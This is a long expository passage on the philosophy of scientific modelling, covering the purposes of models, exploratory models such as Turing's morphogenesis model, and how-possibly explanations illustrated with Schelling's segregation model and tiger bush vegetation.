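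Suppose x starts at 0.2. If r is 2.5, the population goes to 0.4 and then to 0.6, where it stays. If r is 3.2, it alternates between about 0.51 and 0.80 for ever. The larger population overcrowds the habitat and shrinks, and the smaller one then has room to grow back. At 3.5 the population runs through a cycle of four values. At 3.9 it is chaotic, which means that it wanders without settling into any cycle and that tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. These are two histories with r at 3.9:

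| Start | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 7 | Year 9 | Year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.34 |
| 0.201 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

The two populations differ by half a per cent at the start, far less than the error in most counts of wild animals. An ecologist who knew the exact equation and value of r still couldn't predict the population eleven years ahead.

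May's work showed that crowding alone could produce such erratic numbers, which an ecologist who saw them in the field might well have blamed on the weather or bad counting. His random-looking numbers came from a fixed rule, the reverse of Slutzky's discovery about business cycles, in which lottery numbers produced regular-looking waves.

The danger of such an explanation is that one could blame chaos for any irregular series. *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* argues that explanations which cannot generate predictions are suspect, because predictions keep our imaginations in check. The logistic equation does generate a prediction. If each year's population depends only on the last, a graph of each year's figure against the previous year's should form a smooth curve, whereas pure chance would produce a shapeless cloud. Ecologists can therefore test the equation one year at a time,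 even though it is useless for forecasting the eleventh year.

### How other lists compare

In *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, Oreskes names organising data, synthesising information and making predictions as purposes of models. She is wary of the predictions because no model fully specifies a complex natural system, and its predictions therefore carry uncertainties that nobody can fully specify either.

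The specialists in social simulation who proposed the strict definition of prediction list seven purposes for models. Besides prediction, these are explanation, description of a particular case, theoretical exposition (finding out how a set of mechanisms behaves in general), illustration of an idea, analogy, and social learning, in which a group of people build a model together and come to understand one another's views. One of their examples of explanation is a simulation of rice farming in Bali, where a network of temples regulates who gets water and when. The simulation helps explain why this arrangement works so well, but it does not predict that farmers elsewhere will invent it. Their example of social learning comes from northern Thailand, where cattle herders and forestry officials were in conflict over land. Some participants at first refused even to meet the herders, but the two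 sides went on to work together on a simulation of the vegetation and the herds, and ended up planning a joint experiment with new pastures.

The social scientist Scott Page also lists seven uses for models in his book *The Model Thinker*, quoted in *Modeling the social* (2018): to "reason, explain, design, communicate, act, predict, and explore". In *Many-Model Paradigm*, an extract from the book, Page recommends applying several models to the same problem, because every model leaves something out and different models leave out different things.

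The longest of these later lists is by the computer scientist Peter McBurney. McBurney (2012), in *What Are Models for?*, drew on four earlier lists, including Epstein's, and arrived at twelve reasons. The lists line up roughly as follows:

| Use | Epstein | Social simulation | Page | McBurney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating facts | Set aside | Prediction | Predict | Predict |
| Saying why something happens | Explain | Explanation | Explain | Understand reality |
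| Finding out what assumptions imply | Core dynamics | Theoretical exposition | Reason, explore | Understand a model, structure thinking |
| Choosing what to do | Trade-offs, crisis options | – | Act, design | Control, design, resolve trade-offs |
| Working with other people | Educate, train, discipline debate | Illustration, social learning | Communicate | Discussion, training |

Every list includes explanation, working out consequences and some form of communication. The specialists in social simulation don't list helping with decisions as a separate purpose. This is reasonable, because a decision-maker usually wants a model to predict or explain something, and the specialists think the modeller should have to show that it does. Only their list includes plain description, and only McBurney's includes play.

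McBurney also points out, as the other lists do not, that a model of people can change what those people do. Before 1973, traders had no agreed way to price options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton then published models for pricing them. Traders had no other guide, so they began to behave as the models assumed, and the market grew enormously. A forecast can also make itself false. If the radio forecasts heavy traffic on one of two roads, drivers may crowd onto the other. In either case it would be odd to judge the model only by whether its output came true.

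### What a model is for and what modelling is good for

Some items on these lists are purposes that a particular model can serve, while others are benefits of modelling in general. One way to tell is to ask whether a quite different model would have done as well. Hertz needed Maxwell's equations, and a health department planning vaccinations needs a model of how disease spreads, but almost any carefully built model can promote a scientific habit of mind.

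Epstein thinks the most important contribution of modelling is a habit he calls "militant ignorance", a firm commitment to admitting what we do not know and to trusting evidence over authority. He credits this habit to modelling in general rather than to any one model. Page's online course *Model Thinking* likewise gives four reasons for learning to model: to be an intelligent citizen, to think more clearly, to use data, and to decide and design better. A student could gain much of this even from false models.

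Epstein offers no evidence that modellers are humbler than other people. The specialists in social simulation warn that people who have spent a long time with a model start to see the world in its terms. Even if modellers are humbler, their humility gives nobody else a reason to believe their models' results.

Training and new questions fall somewhere in between. The contents of a flight simulator matter, because one that gets stalls wrong will train pilots badly. McBurney notes that investors expect a start-up's business plan to be out of date very quickly. They still ask for one because they can attack its assumptions and learn about the founders from how well they respond, even if they learn very little about the market.

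McBurney also objects that some of the reasons on Epstein's list are really consequences of modelling, at least for an honest modeller. For example, someone who builds a model in order to expose prevailing wisdom as incompatible with the data has decided on the result in advance. An earlier version of McBurney's list, *What use are models?*, makes the same objection to revealing the simple to be complex. I think the objection is fair in these cases, but it seems too strict when McBurney extends it to challenging the robustness of a theory, because a modeller can honestly set out to perturb a theory without knowing whether it will hold up.

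### How much prediction do these reasons need?

Several of Epstein's reasons for building models seem to need prediction, which he had set aside. Troitzsch (2009), in *Not All Explanations Predict Satisfactorily, and Not All Good Predictions Explain*, traced much of the quarrel between Epstein and his critics to the word "prediction", which can mean an answer to any of three questions: what kinds of behavior a system like this can show under various conditions, what kind of behavior a particular system will show in the near future, and what state it will be in, either exactly or within some margin of error. Troitzsch thinks that any good explanation answers the first question, but that many do not answer the third.

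To illuminate core dynamics, a model only needs to show what kinds of behavior can occur. The epidemic model does this by showing that outbreaks die out on one side of a threshold and take off on the other. A model used to bound outcomes has to meet a stricter standard, because a range is of little use if the real outcome often falls outside it.

Offering options in a crisis also requires more. Suppose a government can pay to reduce contacts between people by a fifth. If R₀ is 1.5, this lowers it to 1.2, and by the equation for z the final share infected falls from 58 to 31 per cent. If R₀ is 3, the share falls only from 94 to 88 per cent. The measure helps in both cases, so a rough model is enough for a government that only wants to know whether it helps. A government deciding whether the measure is worth the cost needs to know which case it is in. It also needs some assurance that the real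 epidemic will respond as the model does, because even conditional projections like these can be badly wrong.

Epstein's list should not be judged as a finished theory, since he says that he made it "off the top of my head" and had no room to discuss every item. It works well against the assumption that every modeller is trying to forecast, but it is less helpful for judging whether a particular model has succeeded, because it gives no standard of success for any of the sixteen reasons. The specialists in social simulation go further by describing how a model can fail at each of their purposes. The Kermack-McKendrick model deserves its place in textbooks partly because the threshold remains when some people infect far more others than the rest do. If the threshold had depended on everyone being equally infectious, the model would have misled generations of students, and Kermack and McKendrick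 could still have said that they built it to illuminate core dynamics.

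## What use is a model when there is no settled theory yet?

Kermack and McKendrick could write their epidemic equations because doctors already knew that some diseases pass from person to person. Scientists often start with less knowledge. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted reported that an electric current in a wire turns a compass needle nearby. No theory of the time explained this, and nobody knew which features of the setup mattered, so physicists moved the needle around the wire, reversed the current and noted what changed.

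In 1997 the historian of science Friedrich Steinle and the philosopher of biology Richard Burian independently named such work "exploratory experimentation". Steinle's example was nineteenth-century electromagnetism, where researchers looked for regularities and for the concepts needed to state them. Burian's example was mid-twentieth-century biology, where researchers developed reliable procedures for locating particular molecules in tissue.

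Gelfert (2018), in *Models in Search of Targets*, extends the idea to models. Exploration, for Gelfert, is the attempt to get a grasp of a phenomenon when there is no workable theory of it, and it deserves a place beside prediction and explanation as a central use of models. (The policy analyst Steven Bankes uses "exploratory modelling" differently, for running a model under many sets of assumptions.)

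Gelfert distinguishes exploration from testing a hypothesis. Testing requires a hypothesis and enough agreed background to know what a failed test counts against, and explorers may have neither. Exploration also differs from abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it, as when a doctor infers measles from a rash. The doctor assumes there is one thing to explain, but an explorer may not yet know whether a dozen rashes are one disease or several. Nor is exploration the same as judging which research is promising, which is about spending time and money well. Scientists make those judgments in mature fields too, and doing so may lead them to explore.

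Explorers still use theory. The physicists of 1820 knew a good deal about compasses and batteries.

### A starting point: one car behind another

The most modest of the four uses that Gelfert describes is to give later research somewhere to start. Early models of road traffic borrowed from the physics of fluids and failed to explain many features of how cars flow. In 1953 the American engineer Louis Pipes began instead with one driver following another:

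xₙ₋₁ = xₙ + d + Tvₙ + lₙ₋₁

Here xₙ is the driver's position, xₙ₋₁ the position of the car ahead, lₙ₋₁ the length of that car, d the gap between the two cars when they stand still, and vₙ the driver's speed. The term Tvₙ is the extra gap the driver leaves when moving. If T is one second, a driver going 20 metres per second stays 20 metres further back than at rest.

Suppose cars are 5 metres long and stop 2 metres apart, and T is 1 second. At 20 metres per second each car takes up 27 metres of road, so about 2,670 pass a given point in an hour. Driving faster raises that number by less and less, because a lane can never carry more than one car every T seconds, or 3,600 an hour. The equation also has an obvious fault in that it ignores the time real drivers need to react, which later modellers could add. If the car ahead suddenly slows from 20 to 10 metres per second, the driver behind instantly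 brakes at 10 metres per second per second, which is about as hard as a car can brake.

But scientists intend almost everything they do early in a project to lead somewhere, so even a sketch on the back of an envelope would seem to count as an exploratory model, and the label would then excuse everything. Gelfert concedes that such sketches may qualify and recommends some restraint in using the word "exploratory". He adds that history and context usually let us distinguish uninformed guesswork from exploration that led to better models. We can make that distinction for Pipes because many more refined models were later developed from his equation, but a colleague reading it in 1953 could not have known about them.

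### Predators and prey

Two stronger uses are to prove that a method can work and to offer a potential explanation. Gelfert illustrates both with the equations for predators and prey that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed separately in the 1920s:

dx/dt = x(a − αy)

dy/dt = y(βx − b)

There are x prey and y predators. Without predators, the prey multiply at rate a, and each predator lowers that rate by α. Without prey, the predators die off at rate b, and each prey animal raises the predators' growth rate by β.

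Both populations hold steady if there are b/β prey and a/α predators. Suppose that a equals b, and that the prey start at this balance but the predators start at half of theirs. With so few predators, the prey increase to 1.76 times their balance. With more prey to eat, the predators then increase to 1.76 times theirs. The prey then fall to half their balance, the predators starve back to half of theirs, and the cycle begins again. A small disturbance from the balance sets off a small cycle that neither grows nor dies away, so the balance is strictly neutral, although Gelfert calls it unstable.

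The predator-prey equations are a proof of method because they show that continuous equations can reproduce the rise and fall of animal populations, even though animals come in whole numbers and are born and die one at a time. The proof is limited, because the equations also let a population recover from less than one animal. If the predators start at a hundredth of their equilibrium number, the prey later fall to a hundredth of theirs, which is half a hare when the equilibrium is 50 hares.

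Predator-prey equations offer a possible explanation for cycles that had puzzled ecologists, such as those of lynx and hares in the hunting records from Hudson's Bay. The interaction between two species could produce such cycles without famine or disease. How useful it is to know that something could happen this way is a separate question.

The equations also imply that moderate fishing leaves more prey in the sea, which few people would guess. Over a full cycle the predators end where they began, so their growth rate, βx − b, must average zero. The prey therefore average b/β, and by the same argument the predators average a/α. If fishing boats remove both species at a rate f, smaller than a, the prey's growth rate drops to a − f and the predators' death rate rises to b + f. The average number of prey then rises to (b + f)/β, while the average number of predators falls. Anyone with catch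 records can look for this effect.

In a review of Gelfert's *How to Do Science with Models*, Knuuttila points out that Volterra wanted to know whether the interaction of predator and prey populations could by itself account for their oscillations. Someone with supporting evidence might also use the same equations to explain what actually caused the oscillations. Whether a model is exploratory therefore depends on what someone is using it to do.

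### Turing's embryo

Gelfert's fourth use of exploratory models is to reconsider what they are models of. When a model does not fit its target, researchers can look for a different target instead of making the more natural move of changing the model. Lotka had already moved between subjects in this way. *Forging patterns and making waves from biology to geology* (Ball, 2015) recounts that Lotka described an oscillating chemical reaction in 1910 because he saw it as an analogy for animals eating one another. Gelfert's main example is a model by the mathematician Alan Turing, for which researchers sought a target for about forty years.

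In *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, Turing (1952) asked how a roughly spherical embryo could develop into an animal such as a horse, which is not spherical. If chemicals react and diffuse in a perfectly symmetrical sphere, it will stay symmetrical. Turing answered that real embryos always have small chance irregularities, so a process that makes some of them grow is enough to break the symmetry.

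He showed how this could happen with two neighbouring cells and two chemicals, X and Y, which he called morphogens. In each cell the reactions produce X at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and Y at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1, so X promotes both chemicals and Y holds both back. If every concentration is 1, nothing changes. Both chemicals leak through the wall towards the cell that has less of them, but Y does so nine times as readily. Suppose that by chance the first cell has 1.06 of X and 1.02 of Y, and the second has 0.94 and 0.98. These are the rates of change in the first cell:

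| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Production by the reactions | +0.18 | +0.22 |
| Leakage into the second cell | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Net change | +0.12 | +0.04 |

The second cell loses what the first gains, so the difference between them grows. After one unit of time the first cell has 1.44 of X and the second 0.56.

This is odd, because diffusion normally evens things out. In a sealed cell, X would rise for a while, but Y would rise too and bring both back to 1. When the wall lets Y through, much of it escapes before it can bring X down, and it suppresses X in the next cell instead. If Y leaked as slowly as X, the difference between the cells would die away. *Revisiting Turing's Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (Tyson, 2026) gives the general condition, which is that the uniform state is stable against disturbances that affect all the tissue equally but unstable against certain uneven ones.

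For a whole tissue, with u and v as the two concentrations, the equations are

∂u/∂t = F(u, v) + Dᵤ∇²u

∂v/∂t = G(u, v) + Dᵥ∇²v

where F and G cover the reactions and the D terms cover diffusion. On a ring of cells, one possible result is a set of evenly spaced peaks that stay where they are. Their number is roughly the circumference divided by a "chemical wavelength", which depends on the reaction and diffusion rates. A ring 30 units round with a wavelength of 5 gets six peaks.

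Turing suggested that such peaks might mark where the tentacles of the freshwater animal *Hydra* grow, or the leaves around the stem of woodruff. He acknowledged that if petals formed this way, neighbouring petal numbers should be about equally common across species, but five is extremely common and seven is rather rare. He called his model "a falsification" and hoped only that his "imaginary biological systems" would help people interpret real ones.

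### Dismissal and return

Biologists mostly ignored the paper for decades. Few of them could follow the mathematics, and Ball notes that Turing gave almost no intuitive picture of how the patterns arise. The year after it was published, the discovery of DNA's structure turned attention to genes. In 1972, Hans Meinhardt and Alfred Gierer gave an intuitive explanation in which an activator makes more of itself and spreads slowly, while an inhibitor spreads fast and stops other peaks of activator from forming nearby. They had worked this out on their own before a referee told them about Turing's work.

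By then Turing's mechanism had a simpler rival. In 1969 Lewis Wolpert imagined a strip of tissue with a source of one chemical at the left edge, so that the concentration falls steadily towards the right. Cells turn blue above one threshold, red below a lower one, and white in between, which makes a French flag. A strip twice as long still gets three bands, whereas Turing's mechanism would give it about twice as many stripes. Experiments on chick limbs seemed to support Wolpert's model. Fruit-fly embryos have stripes that look like Turing's, but biologists found that a cascade of genes forms them in stages.

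Chemists in Bordeaux produced the first real Turing pattern in 1990, a band of stationary spots in a strip of gel. In 1995 Shigeru Kondo and Rihito Asai reported that the stripes of a growing angelfish rearrange much as stripes do in a Turing simulation. Researchers also used a laser to destroy part of a stripe on a fish's skin. Under Wolpert's model, the original pattern should have grown back, but Gelfert reports that the stripe below bent upwards into the gap and kept its distance from its neighbours, as in the Turing simulation.

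Researchers later found that zebrafish make their stripes without the two diffusing chemicals in Turing's model. Their black and yellow pigment cells act on one another directly. The model is therefore false of zebrafish if it is read as a claim about a pair of chemicals. Kondo and others kept it as a model of short-range activation and long-range inhibition, whatever produces them. Read this way, it may even apply to the Mediterranean ants that Ball describes, which gather their dead into evenly spaced piles. An ant is more likely to drop a corpse on a large pile, and a large pile leaves the ground around it bare.

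Changing a model's target is legitimate if the new claim can also be tested. Otherwise the model could hardly fail, because its supporters could choose a new target whenever the old one disappointed. Turing's model did fail for the fruit fly, and nobody has rescued it there. The broader version was also testable, since it could have failed the laser experiment.

The two competing explanations now look complementary. In the developing limb, a Turing-like wave seems to space out the digits, and a gradient like Wolpert's makes them differ from one another. Ball reports that drugs that suppress the proteins involved change the number or spacing of digits in predictable ways.

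Muzatko, Daga and Hiscock (2026) write in *Fundamental limits on symmetry breaking by Turing-like activator-inhibitor mechanisms* that the clearest cases in living tissue are hair follicles, fingerprints and the joints of the digits, where a chemical pattern appears before the cells visibly rearrange. They also address an old doubt that simple Turing models form patterns only within a narrow, unrealistic range of parameters. When they simulated the signalling between cells in more detail, they found eight classes of activator-inhibitor system, some of which could start a pattern even when any single parameter varied. This removes a reason to think the mechanism is too fragile for real tissue, but it doesn't show which tissues use it.

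Even hair patterns are not simple to explain. The University of Geneva's *Hair patterns are organized before birth* describes a 2026 study in which a model of cells moving in response to chemical signals reproduced follicle formation in two mammal species. According to the university's *How mammals get their fur?*, the researchers treat this movement as a major component of the process, alongside reaction and diffusion.

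Biologists have also begun to build living systems for the reaction-diffusion model to describe. *A novel reaction-diffusion architecture for engineering self-organized patterns in mammalian cells* (Swedlund, Danan and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for mammalian cells, and *Self-assembly of bacterial volumetric patterns directed by a synthetic reaction-diffusion circuit* presents a similar one for bacteria.

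### Models of things that may not exist

*Two kinds of exploratory models* (Massimi 2019) considers models whose subject, unlike Turing's embryos, is either known not to exist or only hypothetical. Massimi's example of the first kind is Maxwell's model of the ether, which pictured the magnetic field as whirling cells in a mechanical medium. Maxwell called the picture provisional and said it would help rather than hinder anyone who understood it was provisional. The model helped him reach the equations that later guided Hertz.

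Her example of the second comes from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Supersymmetry is the hypothesis that every known kind of particle has an undiscovered partner. It doesn't specify the partners' masses, so physicists choose values, calculate what traces the partners would leave in the detectors, and look for them. In a much simplified case, suppose two unknown masses could each have any of ten values, giving 100 combinations. If a search that would have revealed the partners in 40 of them finds nothing, 60 remain, and physicists know which ones to search next. Massimi calls this knowledge of what is possible modal knowledge.

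Some searches at the collider aren't tied to a specific hypothesis in this way. Beauchemin and Staley contrast these exploratory searches with targeted ones, and argue that we can understand the difference only by looking at the physicists' aims and how those aims shape the procedure. Their argument agrees with Knuuttila's point about models.

However, a map of possibilities can turn out not to be worth the effort. All 60 remaining combinations may be false, and theorists can always propose heavier partners that the collider cannot reach. Physicists have to decide whether to continue the search before they know its outcome.

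### Judging fruitfulness in advance

Feest and Devezer, in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, offer standards that researchers can apply during exploratory work. They object to a habit in psychology of calling any analysis "exploratory" if the researcher thought of it after seeing the data, even if the statistics are invalid and the researcher reports only the striking results. They argue that nobody would send explorers to the Arctic without a plan or equipment. On their account, exploration means systematically varying the conditions of an experiment or the parameters of a model when it is still unclear which concepts apply. They say researchers should state their assumptions and search the possibilities thoroughly.

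By these standards, a back-of-the-envelope sketch worked out for one convenient set of numbers is not exploration. Turing's paper is, because he identified six ways in which a uniform ring can become unstable and worked out when they arise. But thoroughness does not guarantee that the work will lead to anything useful, since a modeller could explore a useless equation just as thoroughly.

*Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues that physicists have good reason to pursue a model that is radically novel or easy to test, even if it lacks the traditional virtues of a good theory. It also argues that the experiments available at the time largely determine which models are worth pursuing. By these criteria, Turing's model deserved some attention in 1952 because it was so new, although it was hard to test because nobody could yet identify the molecules. It was also reasonable for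 a biologist to work on Wolpert's model in the 1970s, since there were experiments to do.

Gelfert thinks that the few researchers who kept Turing's model alive were right to do so, though this is easier to say in hindsight. Philosophers discuss the model because scientists returned to it, and nobody keeps a list of the elegant models that never became useful, so we can't tell from this case how often such patience succeeds. It is also unclear how much of the later success depended on Turing's paper, since Gierer and Meinhardt reached the same mechanism without it.

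But some of the paper's value was clear from the start. Anyone who checked the arithmetic for the two cells in 1952 could see that reaction and diffusion can turn a slight irregularity into a large difference, which would be true even if every animal had turned out to use gradients like Wolpert's. An exploratory modeller can claim that kind of result at once. Turing could not have known whether his result would be useful to biologists, and he claimed only that it should be "of some help".

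## What does a model show when it shows only how something could happen?

Turing's two-cell model showed that a nearly uniform tissue could develop a pattern, but not that any animal develops one in this way. Philosophers distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe what could bring something about, from how-actually explanations, which describe what does. They disagree about whether how-possibly explanations explain anything and whether they are worth having for their own sake.

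The philosopher of history William Dray introduced the idea in 1957, in a book that opposed Hempel's view of explanation as deduction from laws. In one of Dray's examples, people listening to a baseball game on the radio hear that a fielder has caught a ball twenty feet up the outfield fence, which sounds impossible. Then they learn that the fielder climbed a ladder that runs up to the scorekeeper's platform. The ladder removes their reason for thinking the catch was impossible, but it doesn't show that the catch had to happen, because the fielder could still have slipped or dropped the ball.

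Hempel denied that this was a separate kind of explanation. The listeners' surprise determines which fact they need to hear, but a complete explanation would deduce the catch from laws and all the relevant conditions, of which the ladder is only one. Hempel separately used the term "potential explanation" for an argument that has the right form but whose premises may be false.

Later writers often confused these two ideas. As Verreault-Julien points out in *Understanding With Models*, they used Dray's term for Hempel's potential explanations. Dray required the ladder to be real and necessary for the catch, while a potential explanation might cite a ladder that never existed.

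### The blind fish

Biologists often know that a trait evolved but have no record of how. Many fish that live in dark caves, for example, have lost their eyes. Perhaps fish with smaller eyes saved energy and had more offspring. Or perhaps mutations that damage eyes built up because they no longer did any harm.

In the philosopher Robert Brandon's 1990 account, stories like these are how-possibly explanations while the evidence for them is thin, and one may become a how-actually explanation as the evidence improves. David Resnik agreed in 1991 that the two kinds differ in degree, and he valued how-possibly explanations mainly for helping scientists find better theories.

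Patrick Forber objected in 2010 that Brandon had described only how-actually explanations that were not yet fully confirmed. Forber distinguishes three questions: whether saving energy could shrink an organ in some idealised population, whether it could have shrunk the eyes of these particular cave fish, given what we know about them, and whether it did. A biologist can answer the first question without any data on cave fish, and the answer stands even if saving energy turns out not to have shrunk their eyes.

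*Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* (2011) is more permissive and accepts several kinds of how-possibly explanation as part of science. One kind removes an apparent contradiction with what we believed, as Dray's ladder does. Another offers a potential explanation, and a third partly describes a real mechanism and leaves the details for later.

### Schelling's checkerboard

The economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known model of this sort in 1971. He placed two kinds of agent on a checkerboard and let any agent with too few neighbours of its own kind move elsewhere. In a common version, an agent moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind.

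Suppose a town has two neighbourhoods, each with four rows of four houses, and two kinds of household, X and O. A household is content if at least three in ten of the houses next to its own, including diagonally, hold its own kind. At a corner that means one house out of three, and on a side two out of five. In the middle it means three out of eight, so a household there is content even if five of its eight neighbours are of the other kind. At the start X and O alternate, and everyone is content.

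Then the X household in the second house of the second row swaps houses with an O household from the other neighbourhood, for reasons that have nothing to do with the neighbours. From then on, discontented households swap in the same way. This is what happens in the first neighbourhood:

| Start | First swap | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X O X O | X O X O | O O O O | O O O O | O O O O |
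| O X O X | O O O X | O O O X | O O O O | O O O O |
| X O X O | X O X O | O O X O | O O X O | O O O O |
| O X O X | O X O X | O X O X | O O O X | O O O X |

The first swap leaves the X in the top left corner with no X neighbours, and two other Xs with one X neighbour out of five. When those three leave, two more drop to one out of five. Once they leave, the X in the third row has one X neighbour out of eight. It leaves, and the last X, now with none, leaves too. If the second neighbourhood began as the first with X and O switched, it ends up entirely X. Every household that moves is content when it arrives, and no household wanted a neighbourhood without the other kind.

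Schelling's agents moved to empty squares instead of swapping. On large boards with a random start, the sorting is less complete, but agents set to stay only where at least 30 per cent of their neighbours are like them typically end up with about 70 per cent.

Schelling's model produces segregation without strong prejudice. That one case is enough to show that segregation does not require strong prejudice, contrary to what many people had thought. But it does not show that mild preferences segregated Chicago or any other real city. Differences in income, discrimination by institutions and government policy can also keep people apart, and the model includes none of these. Nor does the model show that the residents of segregated cities are only mildly prejudiced.

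Philosophers still disagree about how much the model explains. Reutlinger and colleagues argue that it gives only a how-possibly explanation, since nobody knows how mild preferences combine with the other causes of segregation, whereas physicists do know how gravity and air resistance combine to move a falling leaf. Nguyen replies that the model can give a how-actually explanation, because it supports the true claim that a real city whose residents have such preferences is susceptible to segregation. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, accepts that claim but not Nguyen's conclusion. A city may be susceptible to segregation through mild preferences but have become segregated for other reasons, just as a fragile vase may have been destroyed by melting in a fire.

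### Evidence that an explanation is possible

Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, gives a general account of what such models do. A how-actually explanation says "p because q". A how-possibly explanation says

◇(p because q)

where the diamond means "it is possible that". In Schelling's case, p is the segregation of a city and q is the mild preferences of its residents. The model is not itself the explanation. It is evidence for the claim, in the way that a fossil is evidence for a claim about dinosaurs.

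If "p because q" is true, it is also possible, so someone who learns how something happened also learns one way it could have happened. But learning how it could have happened doesn't establish that it happened that way. We may have excellent evidence that mild preferences could segregate a city while having no evidence that they ever did, or even good evidence that something else was responsible. Brandon holds that a how-possibly explanation still needs more evidence, whereas Verreault-Julien holds that we can already have all the evidence its claim of possibility requires.

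How-possibly explanations can also be false. If q could not happen, it could not have caused p. Young-earth creationists attribute the Grand Canyon to a recent worldwide flood, but such a flood could not have carved it, so their story fails even as a how-possibly explanation. Whether something could happen may depend on the kind of possibility meant. Logic allows a solid ball of uranium a kilometre across, but the laws of physics do not, because the uranium would set off a chain reaction long before the ball reached that size. The same laws allow a gold ball that big, even if none exists.

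The philosopher Raphael van Riel objects that many successful models describe things that could not exist. Physicists sometimes model water as particles and sometimes as a continuous medium, and it cannot be both. Verreault-Julien answers that the claim of possibility is about the world rather than the model, so nobody has to believe that a city could be a checkerboard. This answer seems right, but it assumes that we can translate what happens on the board into a claim about cities, which several critics doubt.

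### Possible as far as we know, or possible in itself

Grüne-Yanoff and Verreault-Julien argued in 2021 that claims about what is possible come in two kinds, which need different evidence. Something is epistemically possible if what we know about the actual world doesn't rule it out. For example, it is epistemically possible that competition with modern humans wiped out the Neanderthals. Something is objectively possible if certain laws or causes allow it, even if we know it isn't the case. For example, it is objectively possible for a fair coin that landed heads this morning to have landed tails.

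One of their cases is a model of trade that the economist Paul Krugman published in 1979. Older theories explained trade by differences between countries, such as better land in one and more machinery in the other. They had trouble with the large trade between similar countries in similar goods, as when France and Germany sell each other cars. Krugman assumed that consumers like variety and that production has economies of scale. Suppose that making x units of any product takes

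l = 10 + x

workers, of whom ten are needed however little the firm makes. Two identical countries have 1,000 workers each, and competition settles on firms that make ten units with 20 workers. Each country then makes 50 products. It could make more, but only in smaller amounts, and each would still need its ten workers. If the countries open their borders and make different products, consumers can choose from 100. Those who spread their spending evenly will buy half of their goods from abroad, although the two countries do not differ at all.

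As a claim of epistemic possibility, this means that scale and variety may be why France and Germany trade cars, for all economists know. Economists can investigate that, and the claim would lose most of its interest if they found that large factories had no cost advantage. As a claim of objective possibility, it means that trade could arise without any differences between countries, which would remain true even if scale explained very little of the trade we observe.

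The other case comes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod and colleagues. In earlier simulations, agents on a grid could play a game with their neighbours in which cheating pays in the short run, and cooperation often survived. One possible explanation was that cooperators were protected by clusters, since an agent's neighbours on a grid tend to be neighbours of one another. Axelrod and colleagues broke up the clusters by giving each agent a few partners drawn at random from the whole population. Cooperation still survived when agents kept the same partners, but collapsed when they got new ones every round. Agents in the simulation copy successful partners, and an agent who copies a cooperator and keeps the same partners will go on playing with that cooperator.

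Human friendships don't form a random network, since our friends often know one another. Random networks therefore can't plausibly explain why an actual village cooperates, so the result has little value as an epistemic possibility. It is still informative as an objective possibility, because it shows that lasting partnerships can sustain cooperation without clusters of mutual friends.

Verreault-Julien observes in a chapter on neural networks that the less we know, the more is epistemically possible. Someone who knows nothing about Neanderthals can't rule out any explanation of their disappearance, but has learned nothing from that. A new epistemic possibility is worth more when we already know a lot that could have ruled it out.

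### Stripes in the desert

The example of tiger bush, a type of vegetation, suggests that many philosophers have taken too simple a view of how-possibly explanations. They have treated these explanations as stages on the way to how-actually ones. On this view, a model starts as a sketch, and scientists add detail and evidence until they know what really happens.

From the air, the vegetation in parts of the dry country around Niamey, Niger, forms stripes like a tiger's. Scientific American's *Tigers in the Desert* explains that such land gets enough water for some vegetation but too little for an even cover. In *On the Origin of Tiger Bush*, Lefever and Lejeune attribute the stripes to a version of Turing's short-range activation and long-range inhibition, in which plants help nearby plants reproduce but compete with more distant ones for resources.

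A line of plots can show how this can work. Suppose that each unit of extra vegetation adds one unit of growth to its own plot and to the plots on either side, and takes one unit from each of the four plots that are two or three places away. If every plot has one unit more than usual, each gains three and loses four, so the vegetation returns to its usual level. Now suppose that three plots have one unit more than usual, the next three have one unit less, and so on along the line. The middle plot of a green stripe gains three units from itself and its neighbours, and four more because the four plots two or three places away are all below their usual level. Each plot at the edge of the stripe gains three units in total. The green stripes therefore gain vegetation and, by the same arithmetic, the bare stripes lose it.

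This leaves out how the plants help one another. They may shade the soil, or their roots may let rain soak in where it would run off bare ground. On the usual view, a model that specified this would be closer to a how-actually explanation because it would contain more detail. Bokulich (2014), in *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, argues that philosophers have paid too little attention to how abstractly a question is framed. If we ask why dry land forms regular bands, the actual answer may be that plants help each other at short range and compete at long range. If we ask what produced the bands on one hillside in Niger, we may have several detailed mechanisms and no way yet to choose between them. A very simple model can therefore be closer to a how-actually explanation than a detailed one, partly because it makes fewer claims that could be false.

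Like the broad version of Turing's model, this abstract explanation can still be tested, in this case by clearing plants. If clearing the nearest neighbours helped seedlings, and clearing plants further off did not, the model would be wrong about that hillside.

Some how-possibly explanations never develop into explanations of how something actually happened. No amount of data would turn Axelrod and colleagues' random networks into an account of a real village. In *Modeling the Possible* (2025), a collection with cases from climate science, synthetic biology, economics and epidemiology, Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues say that philosophers long neglected such uses of models. They blame the assumption that a model represents some actual system, the emphasis on explaining actual events, and in some cases a general suspicion of talk about possibilities.

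Reinhard (2025), in *Elucidating and embedding*, thinks it more useful to ask what scientists do with possibilities than to sort them into types. Drawing on research into the origin of life, Reinhard distinguishes elucidating explanations, which specify a possible process and demonstrate it, from embedding explanations, which show where the thing under study fits among suitably constrained alternatives. For example, a chemist who makes a building block of RNA from simple compounds might contribute to an elucidating explanation, while someone who asks which other molecules could have carried heredity is working on an embedding one. Embedding explanations would remain useful even if we learned exactly how life on Earth began, because we would still want to know whether it could have begun differently.

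### Can we learn from a model with no tie to the world?

In 2009 Grüne-Yanoff argued that we can learn about the world even from what he called minimal models, which have no established resemblance to any real system and do not follow from accepted laws. He said they can give us reason to doubt that something is impossible. His main example was Schelling's checkerboard.

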